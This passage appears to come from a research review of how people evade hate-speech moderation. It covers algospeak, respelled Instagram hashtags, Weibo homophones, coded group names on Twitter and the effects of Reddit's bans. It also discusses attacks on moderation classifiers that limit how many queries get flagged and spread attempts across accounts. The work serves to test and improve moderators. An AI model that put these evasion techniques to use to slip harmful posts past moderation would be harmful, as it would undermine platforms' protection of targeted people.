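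Removed posts over-represent evasion that failed. Code words make up 10% of the evasive posts here but only 1% of the removed ones, so a researcher with access only to removals might conclude that code words hardly matter. Reported posts over-represent evasion that readers noticed and objected to. Code words are only 3% of these, because readers outside the group don't recognise them and readers inside it don't complain. 395 posts appear in neither collection, and even a researcher with both could not tell how many posts are missing or which forms of evasion they use.

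The choice of sample can also determine the score in advance. If researchers test the platform's own moderator on the posts it removed, its recall is 100%. Its recall on the reported posts is zero because it missed them all. Its true recall in this example is 51.5%. Either collection can still be useful for testing a different moderator or a later version of the same one.

Removals also depend on how many moderators a platform pays for in each language. When Tonneau and colleagues simulated Twitter's review queue, reported staffing levels left posts in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese effectively unmoderated. A collection of removed posts would probably contain few evasive posts in those languages, even if evasion was common.

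The Roblox study has a related gap, since anyone who evaded the filter from the start could not be among the 94 users. Its data processing may also have removed evidence. The team read the chat from video recordings and, to avoid counting a message twice, deleted any text more than 85% similar to another. That rule could easily delete a message that an evader resent with one letter changed. Guo and colleagues left out comments that were unclear without context, which excluded evasion that works only within a conversation.

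Experts who label a random sample of all posts avoid most of these biases, but they have to read many posts to find a few evasive ones. If 0.7% of posts are hateful and a tenth of those are evasive, only about one post in 1,400 is both. The experts will also miss whatever they can't decode. Wan and colleagues, who are native speakers of Chinese with training in linguistics, found some codes hard to interpret even though they were looking for them.

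### Keeping a sample up to date

Once researchers publish a field sample, it becomes a fixed test, which can leak into training data while evaders move on. Wang and colleagues have already used Guo's RedNote comments as source material for SinoGlyphBench, and Ye, Le and Lee built a benchmark from human-written spellings in *NoisyHate*. A sample can also already be old when it is published. CodedLang came out in 2026, but its latest reviews are from 2022.

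Wan and colleagues' data also suggest how much a single collection misses. Of the 184 codes they found, 111 appeared only once. The standard Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next sighting will be a new code by dividing the number of codes seen once by the total number of sightings. CodedLang has at least 961 sightings, so the estimate is roughly one in nine. The true figure is probably higher, because the search found repeats of known codes more easily than new ones.

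Repeated sampling would catch some of these new forms. *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, a 2025 paper, looks for new derogatory terms in a live stream of about 1% of a platform's public posts. A platform could go further by collecting and labelling a new sample in the same way every few months. If it ran the same version of its moderator on each sample, a falling score would point to a change in the posts.

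### How common each form of evasion is

Field samples can provide an estimate of how often people use each form of evasion. Attacks can't, because the frequencies in their output reflect only the algorithm. Wan and colleagues, for example, found 19 coded reviews among 5,391, or 0.35%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.55%, and not all of these writers were trying to avoid moderation.

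Researchers need many more examples to compare forms of evasion, and they usually find them by adding a keyword search. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, some selected at random and others because they contained known coded terms. They found coded language in 44.8% of the posts. The keyword search made this share far higher than on the platforms themselves.

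Researchers can correct for this if they know how common the search terms are. Suppose 2% of a platform's posts contain a listed term, and 60% of those posts are coded, compared with 1% of all the others. In a sample drawn half from each group, 30.5% of posts would be coded, but weighting the groups by their real size gives 2.2%. In this example, 45% of all coded posts contain no listed term, so a keyword search alone would miss them.

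The uncorrected counts can still help developers decide what to fix first, as long as they remember that the search terms influenced the counts. Firoozfar and colleagues found sound-alikes in 331 posts, abbreviations in 240 and altered spellings in 151. They asked GPT-5.4 which posts contained coded language, without asking whether the posts broke any rule. Without a list of coding methods in its prompt, the model missed about 117 of the posts with sound-alikes and 98 of those with abbreviations, but only 31 of those with altered spellings, the form that English test suites mostly cover. It missed 41% of the posts with ciphers, the same share as for abbreviations. But only 63 posts used a cipher, so fixing that weakness would have caught at most 26 more posts.

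## Do ordinary users change their wording to avoid moderation?

Posts collected from real platforms show how people write, but seldom whether they are trying to get past a moderator. If hardly anyone outside a laboratory tried to evade moderation, platforms would have little reason to worry about the attacks that researchers invent.

The best evidence that ordinary users change their wording to avoid moderation is algospeak. TikTok users write "unalive" instead of "kill" or "suicide", and "seggs" instead of "sex", because they expect software to remove or hide posts with the usual words. The name, a blend of "algorithm" and "speak", appeared around 2021, and a Washington Post article made it widely known the following year.

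People who use algospeak such as "unalive" want every reader to understand it but moderation software not to detect it. A politician who uses a dog whistle, by contrast, wants some listeners to miss its meaning. *Stronger Together* (2025) describes dog whistles as indirect political language that wins support from one group without provoking another.

### How substitutes arise and spread

Substitute words often originate when a creator's video disappears and the creator guesses which word was responsible, replaces it and posts again. Other creators copy the new word, and it can become very different from the original as it spreads. For example, someone wrote "lesbian" as "le$bian", people began reading the dollar sign aloud, and "le dollar bean" became a running joke and then a word in its own right.

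Humour helps such words spread. NPR's *From gr\*pists to nip nops, how self-censorship shapes the language of TikTok* (2025) reports that some users treat algospeak as a game, while others feel they need it to share their experiences and get views. The linguists Calhoun and Fawcett, in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, found that creators alter sound, spelling, meaning and even gesture, much as people do in older kinds of wordplay. They identify queer, disabled and Black creators as the main inventors of algospeak.

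Once enough people know a substitute, it becomes ordinary vocabulary. If a platform restricts the usual terms and everybody adopts substitutes, people have the same conversations in different words. *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms* describes a search for an algospeak term on Tellmi, a mental health platform where human reviewers check posts. The search returned harmless posts, so the reviewers had evidently accepted the word.

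Evasive posts are hard to count because someone who writes "unalive" today may be avoiding a moderator or may have picked up the word from friends.

### Seven forms

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) uses a published taxonomy with seven forms. The table gives a well-known example of each, though some examples could fit in more than one row.

| Form | Example | Usual wording |
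|---|---|---|
| Spelling changed to a non-word | depressi0n | depression |
| Spelling changed to another word | corn | porn |
| Abbreviation | ED | eating disorder |
| Emoji | a picture of a brain | brain |
| Paraphrase | clock app | TikTok |
| Repurposed word | cornucopia | homophobia |
| Sound-alike | ouid | weed |

A spell-checker might correct "depressi0n", but it would not change "cornucopia", which is spelled correctly. A test made up of misspellings therefore covers only a small part of the ways people change their wording.

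### Interviews with TikTok creators

Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, asked creators why they use algospeak. In June 2022 they collected 70 common algospeak terms, searched TikTok for each one and messaged 198 creators who had used them. They interviewed 19 creators, who were between 19 and 32 years old and mostly white, female and American, and who had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers.

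Most of the creators had received at least one official penalty from TikTok, such as a removed video or a temporary ban on uploading. All of them described the penalised videos as harmless. TikTok kept removing one queer creator's videos as hate speech because they contained a reclaimed anti-gay slur, until the creator replaced part of the word with an emoji. A sex educator used emojis to avoid penalties for nudity, and a book reviewer used a substitute for "murder" when discussing fiction.

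These accounts are the creators' own, and the team did not recruit from videos that showed graphic nudity, violence or extremism. The interviews are therefore good evidence that people with harmless posts use algospeak, but they can't establish whether these people outnumber those who use it to post hate.

Most participants thought that TikTok's software searched captions, hashtags and on-screen text for particular words. Many suspected that it also checked the soundtrack, so some whispered risky words or spoke the substitutes aloud. They usually began by replacing a single word. When they felt that TikTok had started detecting respellings, they moved to new words, emojis or gestures. They considered a new word like "unalive" safer than a respelled one, and some distrusted substitutes that had become too popular. The audience also had to understand the substitute and be able to find the video.

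### Guesses about moderation

The creators had no reliable way to check these theories. One estimated that algospeak worked about 90% of the time. But if TikTok removed one in ten of a creator's videos regardless of wording, substitutes would appear to work 90% of the time without having any effect.

Shadowbanning, in which a platform secretly limits how many people see a post, is even harder to confirm, because a video may also get few views if people don't find it interesting. Five participants believed that TikTok had shadowbanned them. Three others suspected that creators were blaming shadowbans for disappointing view counts, and one of them called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". A TikTok spokeswoman told The New York Times in 2022 that users' fears were misplaced, since many popular videos discuss topics related to sex.

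However, some of the guesses were right. When the interviewers searched TikTok for their 70 substitutes, three searches returned only a reminder of the rules or a helpline number, so TikTok already recognised those terms. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Klug says that TikTok soon detects simple respellings and people then switch to something else. Other substitutes last longer. The study that searched Tellmi also found mental health terms that got past moderation on TikTok, Tumblr and Instagram.

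Roblox players get more feedback, because the platform visibly replaces blocked text with hash marks. Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues found them in 88,273 of the two million messages they recovered, or about 4%. Some players responded by trying variants until one got through, a crude version of the searches that researchers automate. A small number of players accounted for most of the filtered messages, and the team studied only players with at least seven filtered messages. Repeated evasion clearly happens outside laboratories, but the study can't show what share of players do it.

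### Most people who use algospeak are probably not hateful

Researchers increasingly see coded wording as resistance to moderation that users consider unjust, according to *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*. They once associated it mainly with extremists, harassers and people who spread misinformation.

*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) reports a survey of 627 people in Britain who had posted on TikTok. About 35% said they had posted swear words, 19% political content and 3% hate speech. The hate speech figure is probably too low, because people may not admit to posting hate or may not recognise it as hate.

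Only 12.8% of respondents reported that TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14.1% believed it had suppressed their posts. But on average, respondents thought TikTok's software censored at least some swearing, political content and non-erotic posts about sex, although they believed the rules allowed such posts or weren't sure. Bisexual respondents were more likely than straight ones to believe that TikTok censored erotic content, even though they had not lost more of it themselves. Ungless and colleagues suggest that such beliefs come partly from other people's stories.

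The survey did not ask who used algospeak, but Ungless later studied why people used it. *Sexual violence and algospeak, or my case against grape* (2025), a blog post that summarises the results, reports that the main influence was the topic, and that people mostly changed their wording when they believed TikTok moderated it. For some groups, particularly Black users, algospeak was also a chance to be creative.

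People whose posts do break the rules also have a reason to change their wording. Ungless and colleagues cite a survey by Haimson and colleagues in which Black and trans users reported losing posts that followed the rules, while conservative users more often reported losing posts that broke them. Anyone in either group might disguise their wording, so a disguised word is weak evidence that a post is hateful.

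Algospeak is an even weaker sign of hate because hateful posts are rare. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, as in HateDay, and algospeak appears in 10% of hateful posts and 1% of others, then among 100,000 posts, 70 hateful ones and 993 others would contain it. Although these assumptions are unfavourable to people who use algospeak, 93% of the posts containing it would not be hateful.

### Harmless algospeak as a control

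If developers train a moderator only on rule-breaking posts that use an evasive spelling, it may learn to treat the spelling itself as a violation. Suppose that people on the pineapple platform start writing "p1neapple". Some are praising the banned topping, but others are discussing allergies and fear that the moderator removes every post about the fruit. A moderator trained only on the first group's posts may flag "I'm allergic to p1neapple", and people with allergies would then have to find another spelling.

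Several TikTok creators described something similar. They believed that TikTok had learned what their substitute words meant but still ignored the context, so it began to remove harmless videos that contained them.

Kaushik and colleagues recommend that Roblox combine language models with regularly updated lists of slang and code words. Lists are fast and need little computing power, and they suit blocking swearing in a children's game. For hate speech, a match would be a better reason to examine the post more closely than to remove it.

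A test that contains only hateful algospeak can't detect this problem. Suppose moderator A flags 80% of hateful posts with algospeak and 60% of harmless ones, while moderator B flags 70% of the hateful posts and 5% of the harmless ones. The table applies these rates to the 1,063 posts with algospeak in the earlier example.

| | Moderator A | Moderator B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged (of 70) | 56 | 49 |
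| Harmless posts flagged (of 993) | 596 | 50 |
| Precision | 9% | 49% |

In practice, A would catch seven more hateful posts than B but raise 546 more false alarms. A would look better on a test with only hateful posts, because such a test can't measure false alarms.

A test should therefore include hateful and harmless posts that use the same substitutes. Otherwise a moderator could do well by learning which substitutes the test uses in hateful posts. Plainly worded versions of all the posts would provide a baseline. Guo's RedNote sample comes close to this design, but its harmless comments mostly contain wordplay and typing errors. Posts by people who feared wrongful removal, such as sex educators and abuse survivors, would also be useful.

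Reclaimed slurs are similarly hard to moderate because the moderator has to work out how the writer is using the word. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compares language models' decisions on such slurs with people's judgments and examines whether different prompts can make the models more sensitive to culture. Researchers could study algospeak the same way, with labels from people in the communities that use it.

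A post without hate speech can still break another rule. TikTok bans posts that promote suicide but allows stories of recovery, and "unalive" could appear in either. *Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok* argues that moderation that covers algospeak may limit how much harmful material reaches vulnerable young people. It also acknowledges that users may see this as censorship, lose trust in suicide prevention or move to less regulated sites. A platform could reasonably check posts containing "unalive" more carefully, but a hate speech test should count a flag on one of these non-hateful posts as an error only if the flag is for hate speech.

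### How common algospeak is and how well models read it

In a 2022 poll reported by Forbes, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emojis or alternative phrases to get around moderation. This suggests that the habit is widespread, but the poll counts someone who did it once the same as someone who does it every day. It also doesn't measure how many posts contain algospeak, or how many of those are hateful.

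The counts by Wan's and Firoozfar's teams can't fill that gap, because one team read restaurant reviews and the other collected its data partly by searching for coded terms. Fillies and colleagues found no large dataset of algospeak, so they wrote their own.

They started with 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered roughly 10% to 50% of the words in each, using each of the seven forms, producing 700 altered statements. They asked seven language models to identify the misinformation and restore the original words. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, still flagged more than 80% of the statements when about half the words were misspelled. With repurposed words, it missed half of the statements after an average of 2.7 replacements. It could restore most misspellings and sound-alikes, but when a statement contained a single repurposed word, it recovered the original only 40% of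 the time.

At least for misspellings, the results contradict the team's remark that current classifiers can't detect algospeak. They may also underestimate how well models recognize established terms such as "unalive", because a researcher chose the replacements for this experiment. "Unalive" has appeared online for years, often with explanations, and models' training data probably contains many examples of it.

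Newer models can still differ in which text they label as coded. Wan and colleagues gave several models a definition and some examples, then had them identify Chinese reviews that contained coded language. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most but raised more false alarms, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision. DeepSeek-V3.2 best balanced finding coded language with avoiding false alarms. These results don't show how well the models can separate hateful algospeak from harmless algospeak, which a platform needs them to do.

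### Measuring its share of hateful posts

Researchers could get a first estimate from existing data. HateDay's random tweets include about 1,700 that annotators labelled as hateful. Experts could reread these and record which contain algospeak. If a tenth did, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points across all 1,700, but much larger for any one language or country.

That estimate would be a minimum, because the annotators labelled any hate they couldn't decode as harmless. If one in a thousand of the other 238,000 tweets were disguised hate, that would add about 238 tweets to the 170 already found, and algospeak's share of hateful tweets would rise from 10% to 21%. Experts who know the relevant communities would therefore also need to reread a random sample of the supposedly harmless tweets. The sample would have to be large, because at that rate 10,000 tweets would include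 only about ten disguised ones.

The wording of a post alone leaves the poster's motive uncertain. Platforms have better evidence, because they can see when someone's post is removed and the same person soon submits a reworded version. Outside researchers could look for people who post about the same subject on several sites. Someone who writes "unalive" on TikTok but "suicide" on a site with lighter moderation is probably trying to avoid TikTok's moderation, while someone who writes "unalive" everywhere may just use that word.

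## How a community's vocabulary changes after a ban

Evasive wording goes out of date, and the speed of that change determines how long a fixed test stays useful. If evaders replace their substitute terms every few weeks, the test will soon measure only whether a moderator knows old ones. The best evidence on how quickly these terms change comes from platforms that banned particular words or forums, because researchers can compare posts from before and after the ban.

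### Restricted hashtags on Instagram

In April 2012 Instagram restricted hashtags that people used to promote eating disorders. It stopped returning search results for some and put a warning on others. Many people who used the tags began to spell them differently. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied the change, and Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues analysed the same data further in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017).

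Chancellor's team collected 6.5 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014. They used search patterns and manual checks to identify 672 altered spellings of 17 restricted tags. About 2.4 million posts contained at least one of these 689 tags, and roughly half of those contained only altered spellings. The share of posts with an altered tag was 13.1 percentage points higher after the restrictions than before.

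The spellings also moved further from the originals. Stewart and colleagues measured this by edit distance. For example, "#pynapple" is two edits from "#pineapple", and "#pynapl" is four. In their regressions, the odds that a post contained a spelling four edits away grew by about 4% a week, doubling every four to five months. The odds for spellings one edit away fell slightly.

However, a larger edit distance doesn't always make a tag harder to detect. The most common four-edit versions only added digits, underscores or repeated letters, as in "#pineapple_123", which a program can easily remove.

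Posters who altered their tags still reached an audience. Chancellor's team found that posts with altered tags drew more engagement. Stewart's team found that spellings further from the original tag were weakly associated with more likes, even among posts by the same person, but found no association with comments.

Newcomers drove much of the change. People used altered spellings most in their first weeks of posting about eating disorders, then gradually returned towards standard spellings. Meanwhile, later newcomers introduced spellings that were further from the standard. Stewart and colleagues note that some apparent newcomers may have been banned users with new accounts.

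A before-and-after comparison can show that spelling changed around the time of the restrictions, but not that the restrictions caused the change. For example, Instagram released its Android app in the same week, which brought in many new users. Odd spellings might also have been coming into fashion everywhere.

To check whether altered tags were a general fashion, Stewart and colleagues looked at Twitter, which had not restricted the tags. Only 15% of 4,043 tweets contained an altered tag, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts, and Twitter's share did not change significantly after April 2012. This makes it much more likely that the restrictions caused the change on Instagram, but it can't rule out another cause that affected only Instagram. The Twitter sample also began just three months before the restrictions, so the comparison could have missed a small change.

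Some users later avoided hashtags and any other text that would link their posts to eating disorders, according to *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018). A researcher who counted spellings might conclude that these users had stopped posting about the subject.

Others kept respelling their tags. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) lists ten tags that TikTok users adopted to evade moderation of the same subject. In more than half of the recorded uses, the tag appeared alongside one about recovery, so the altered spelling alone was a poor sign of harmful content.

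### Homophones on Weibo

Sina Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, removes posts that the government considers sensitive, using keyword filters and many human reviewers. Some users replace forbidden words with others that sound similar. For example, they have written "river crab" in place of "harmonise", a slang term for censorship, because the two sound almost the same in Chinese.

Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and submitted each one twice from new accounts, once unchanged and once with some words replaced by homophones that a program chose. Of the posts that appeared on the site, about 41% in each group were gone after 48 hours. Among the posts that Weibo removed without closing the account, the altered ones had lasted 3.9 hours on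 average and the originals 1.3 hours.

That threefold difference is uncertain because it rests on only 31 originals. The averages exclude another 195 originals that disappeared when Weibo blocked or froze the whole account.

Weibo can add a popular homophone to its list of forbidden words, but the program picked at random from many homophones. The team estimated that the substitutes for one forbidden word would match about 47,000 innocent posts a day, which human reviewers would need more than 15 hours to read. Because a program chose the words, the experiment does not measure how fast people invent new ones. It suggests that a list of known substitutes does little against someone who picks a different one for every post.

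### Coded names for groups on Twitter

In September 2016, racist Twitter users began using everyday words, including the names of internet companies, as code for ethnic and other groups. They called this Operation Google and hoped to get past automated moderation such as Google's Conversation AI, the project behind Perspective. The code worked partly like a dog whistle, because an outsider who saw a single tweet might take the word literally and the writer could deny meaning anything else.

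In *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017) collected tweets containing the known code words from September 23, when someone reportedly first used the code, to October 18. Coded hate peaked around October 4, less than two weeks after it began. They connect the peak with the second presidential debate, but the debate was on October 9.

When the team later checked the users who had posted the most coded hate, they found no new terms. The paper came out in March 2017, so at most five months had passed. This code apparently spread within days and then stayed the same for a while, so a test written in mid-October would have remained useful for some time.

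A keyword filter could not have stopped people from using a company's name as a hateful code word, since most people who write the name mean the company. Magu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,999 labelled tweets, about half of them hateful. It caught 83% of the hateful tweets but also flagged 25% of the rest. If only one use in a hundred were hateful, about 3% of the tweets it flagged would be hateful. Newer models use context much better, but they still have to learn that the word has a second meaning.

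### Less hate speech after Reddit's bans

In 2015 Reddit banned whole forums instead of words, closing r/fatpeoplehate, where users ridiculed fat people, and a forum devoted to racism against Black people. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues followed 22,211 users of the first forum and 3,347 of the second. They matched each user with someone from similar forums whose account was close in age, score and number of posts.

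To measure hate speech, the team found the 100 words that most distinguished each forum from Reddit as a whole before the bans. They read examples of each word's use and kept only those used mostly in hate speech, 18 for the first forum and 23 for the second. After the bans, many users left Reddit. Among those who stayed, the use of these words fell by 91% and 81% relative to the matched users.

A list made before the bans can't include words that users adopted afterwards, so the real fall in hate speech may have been smaller than measured. Suppose a group uses listed words 100 times a week before a ban and 20 times a week afterwards. If half of its remaining hate speech uses new terms, the true total is 40, still a fall of 60%. New terms would have to make up 80% of the group's hate speech after the ban to cancel the fall. Even on Instagram, where people had a strong reason to respell their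 tags, only about half the posts contained an altered one.

The results for the full lists of 100 words hint at substitution. Among users of the racist forum, use of these words fell by only 59%. The full list includes ordinary words that often appear in racist arguments, so some users may have given up the slurs but kept making the arguments. Alternatively, they may have been using the ordinary words innocently.

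A more serious problem is that the count before the bans included posts in the forums that Reddit then closed. Closing them removed a large source of hate speech even if nobody behaved differently elsewhere. In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) avoided this problem by counting slurs only in comments outside the roughly 2,000 forums that Reddit banned in June 2020. Slurs fell by about 20%. The fall remained when they compared users within the same discussions, so people moving to politer discussions doesn't fully explain it.

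This estimate is better evidence that people changed how they wrote, but new vocabulary could offset the drop much more easily. If slurs on the researchers' list fell from 100 to 80, the total would still be 100 with unlisted terms making up only 20% of the remaining hate speech. Di Lizia and Shevchenko are now studying changes in language beyond slurs.

Reddit and Instagram may differ because Instagram restricted tags, while Reddit closed whole forums. An Instagram user could rejoin the same community by respelling a tag, but respelling a slur would not reopen a forum. Reddit users opened copies of the forums, but Reddit banned these or users abandoned them within weeks. Some people moved to Voat, a rival site where they could use the old words freely. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate there.

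### How researchers find new coded terms

Researchers could check for substitution after a ban by looking for words that a group has started to use. They could find these by comparing communities, as Chandrasekharan's team did to build their lists. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, by Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues, likewise looks for uncommon words that are over-represented in one Reddit community, and uses them to follow its members before and after a ban. Because these words are chosen by how often the group uses them, they identify the group but aren't necessarily hateful.

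The words that appear around a code word can reveal it, even if the code word is also a common word. Suppose pineapple lovers on the pineapple platform start writing "submarine" instead of "pineapple". In their posts, "submarine" would appear near "pizza", "slice" and "cheese", while in other people's posts it would appear near "navy" and "torpedo". A word embedding trained on the group's posts would therefore place "submarine" close to words for other pizza toppings. Taylor (2017), in *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media*, used this idea after identifying extremist communities and collecting their members' posts.

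The same comparison works across time. If a word's usual neighbours change from one year to the next, it may have gained a new meaning. Most such changes have nothing to do with hate, so someone still has to read examples.

In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) looked for English words that have both an offensive and an ordinary meaning, such as "snowflake". They combined nine existing lists of abusive or offensive words, for a total of 21,263 entries. Removing duplicates, very short words and words without a suitable Wiktionary entry left 6,696. Of these, 2,503 had both a neutral and an offensive definition and appeared at least four times in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and at least four times in online posts from 2001 to 2024.

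Next, Franzese and colleagues had a language model filter the 2,503 words using only their definitions. They hid the words themselves because models tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it always had been. This step left 522 words, and further prompts and manual checks reduced them to 19. The model's output depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added two worked examples, along with quotations showing the words in use, the model kept 2,427 words instead of 522.

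The final 19 words come with 117 definitions, 44 of them derogatory or hateful, which could help researchers test whether a moderator can tell the meanings apart. But the method can't find a code word missing from all nine lists. It also can't measure how quickly a word changed, since it has no texts between 1964 and 2001.

### Tests on later language

In a time-split evaluation, researchers train a moderator on posts up to a set date and test it on later ones. A random split hides the effect of new language because it puts posts from every period in both the training and test sets. Franzese and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Florio and colleagues in which F1 fell by more than 10% to 15% on posts written long after the training data.

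Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, scored 20 models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. F1 on hateful posts fell over the period for most models, including GPT-4o, which had the best average but dropped from 0.76 to 0.60. They suggest that models rely on older associations between words and miss newer ones.

The published scores suggest another explanation. FLAN-T5-small, one of the smallest models, never correctly identified a hateful post. If it labelled every post as harmless, its score on harmless posts gives the share of each year's posts that were hateful. Combining that share with GPT-4o's two F1 scores gives its approximate recall and false positive rate.

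| Year | Hateful share of posts | GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 81% | 31% |
| 2018 | 38% | 0.71 | 88% | 36% |
| 2019 | 33% | 0.67 | 87% | 36% |
| 2020 | 32% | 0.64 | 81% | 34% |
| 2021 | 30% | 0.63 | 85% | 37% |
| 2022 | 29% | 0.60 | 81% | 36% |

GPT-4o caught about the same share of hateful posts in 2022 as in 2017. Its F1 fell mainly because hateful posts made up a smaller part of the later samples, which lowers precision. Even with its 2017 recall and false positive rate, its F1 in 2022 would have been only about 0.63.

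GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, later than every post in the test, so this wasn't a true time-split evaluation. A model that has already been trained on text about new slang may handle it well. A stricter test would use posts written after the model's training ended.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also replaced a word with a recent coinage in each of 341 sentences, without changing the meaning. GPT-4o's decision differed between the two versions of a sentence in 9.4% of cases, and Perspective's in 2.9%. Most such coinages are ordinary new words like "doomscrolling", so these rates may not apply to words people use to get past a moderator.

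The team concludes that fixed benchmarks do not reliably predict performance over time. The models' rankings on HateCheck and on the yearly posts had a correlation of −0.27, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.59 to 0.13. With so few models, the true relation could be moderately negative, absent or slightly positive.

### Estimating a test's useful life

A test stays useful as long as it covers most of the forms evaders currently use. Suppose a new test covers 90% of evasive posts, and that share shrinks by 5% of its current value each month. After a year, the test would cover just under half of evasive posts.

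Researchers could measure the real rate by regularly sampling posts from real platforms without relying on searches for known terms. If experts recorded the form of each evasive post, the researchers could calculate how much of the evasion in each new sample an older test covers.

How long a test stays useful will depend on how broadly it defines a form of evasion. The people on Instagram used 672 spellings of 17 tags, but far fewer kinds of alteration. A test that listed particular spellings would have gone out of date quickly, while one that generated new examples of added digits or repeated letters would have stayed useful for longer. Neither test would cover a switch to an unrelated code word.

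Researchers who run an unchanged moderator on each sample should compare its recall and false positive rate instead of its F1, which also depends on the share of posts that are hateful. If recall falls on the evasive posts but not on plainly worded versions of them, the new wording is probably the cause.

Platforms could publish the dates on which they restricted a term or updated a moderator. Without these dates, researchers can't tell how long evaders took to respond. Instagram never announced when its restrictions began, so Chancellor's team had to estimate the date.

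## How much can a poster learn from the deployed system?

The people on Instagram and TikTok who changed their wording usually had very little information from the platform to guide them. HateBench's attacks had much more, since they received an exact score after every attempt and often made hundreds of attempts per post. If real evaders have nothing like that access, a high attack success rate in the laboratory may be a poor measure of the danger to a platform.

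### Four kinds of feedback

Suppose a writer on the pineapple platform tries two spellings of the banned word in two posts, and the moderator scores them 0.76 and 0.74. The table shows what the writer would learn in four settings, if each platform acts on scores above 0.7.

| Setting | What the writer sees | What the writer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Public scoring service | Both scores, at once | The second spelling is slightly better |
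| Immediate, visible removal | Two removals | Neither spelling works |
| Delayed decision | Nothing for a day, then two removals | Neither spelling works, but people had a day to read both posts |
| Silently reduced reach | Two posts with few views | Perhaps nothing |

Delaying removal slows an evader's learning, but it also gives them part of what they want, because the post stays up in the meantime. Someone who posts an insult during a live event may not care if the platform removes it the next morning.

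Even a poster who sees that a post was removed can misjudge the reason. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes Facebook's defences against spam as four layers. The first three check whether the user is a program, whether the account is genuine, and whether it behaves like an ordinary user's. Only the fourth examines the content for things like nudity or hate speech. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and may spend days rewording a post that Facebook blocked because of the account. The same post can also get different responses at different times.

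Platforms sometimes hide their response from the poster. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) explains that an account suspected of phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords) could still see its own messages, but the intended victims could not. The aim was to make the attacker take longer to notice and change tactics.

Reduced reach is even harder to detect. If a creator's views typically vary by a factor of two from post to post and demotion halves them, the creator would need about 16 posts with the old wording and 16 with the new to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few TikTok creators would run that experiment.

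### What an attempt costs

Most researchers count every query as equally expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for platforms, where a harmless post costs almost nothing but a flagged one can lead to a warning or a ban. They propose the formula

cost = *Q* × *c* + *F* × *f*,

where *Q* is the total number of queries, *F* is the number that the moderator flags, *c* is the small cost of any query and *f* is the extra cost of a flagged one.

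They used the platforms' published rules to estimate that a flagged attempt hurts a poster roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. At the time, Meta stopped an account from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, while Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day.

In the greedy search on "Pineapple makes every pizza better", seven of the 11 queries scored above the threshold. If each had counted as a violation, the writer would have reached Meta's one-day restriction while altering one sentence. HateBench's strongest attack used an average of 329 queries per text against Perspective. If half of those were flagged, an evader who abandoned each account after seven violations would use up about 24 accounts on one post.

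Attackers can reduce the number of flagged queries. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, a standard attack needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. Their own version needed 311 queries but only 79 were flagged, so an attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. It moves towards the detector's boundary in small steps from the harmless side and stops as soon as the detector flags an image. The standard attack repeatedly halves the remaining distance, so its images are flagged much more often. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) have since developed attacks that balance flagged and unflagged queries according to the burden each places on the attacker.

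These results are for images, which an attacker can change by tiny amounts. Text can't be changed so gradually, so the savings may be smaller. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert defenders. An evader could spread the queries over many accounts, as Stein and colleagues found attackers doing to get around rate limits. The evader would then have to acquire those accounts and keep Facebook from recognising them as fake.

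### Twelve attempts at one in ten

An evader who learns nothing from failure can still succeed by persisting. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 12, this is 1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or about 0.72. A moderator that catches 90% of altered posts therefore stops only 28% of people willing to try twelve times. To stop 90% of them, it would have to catch about 99.1% of individual attempts. At the 90% catch rate, 52% of evaders would get a post through within seven attempts, the number that triggered Meta's first restriction.

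However, the attempts are often not independent. Many moderators give identical text the same score every time, so resubmitting an unchanged post gains nothing. Different wordings of a post can also share whatever got the first one blocked. Suppose half of all posts pass with probability 0.2 per attempt and the other half never pass. The average is still 0.1, but the chance of success within twelve attempts falls to 47%. If a tenth of posts always pass and the rest never do, the chance stays at 10% regardless of the number of attempts.

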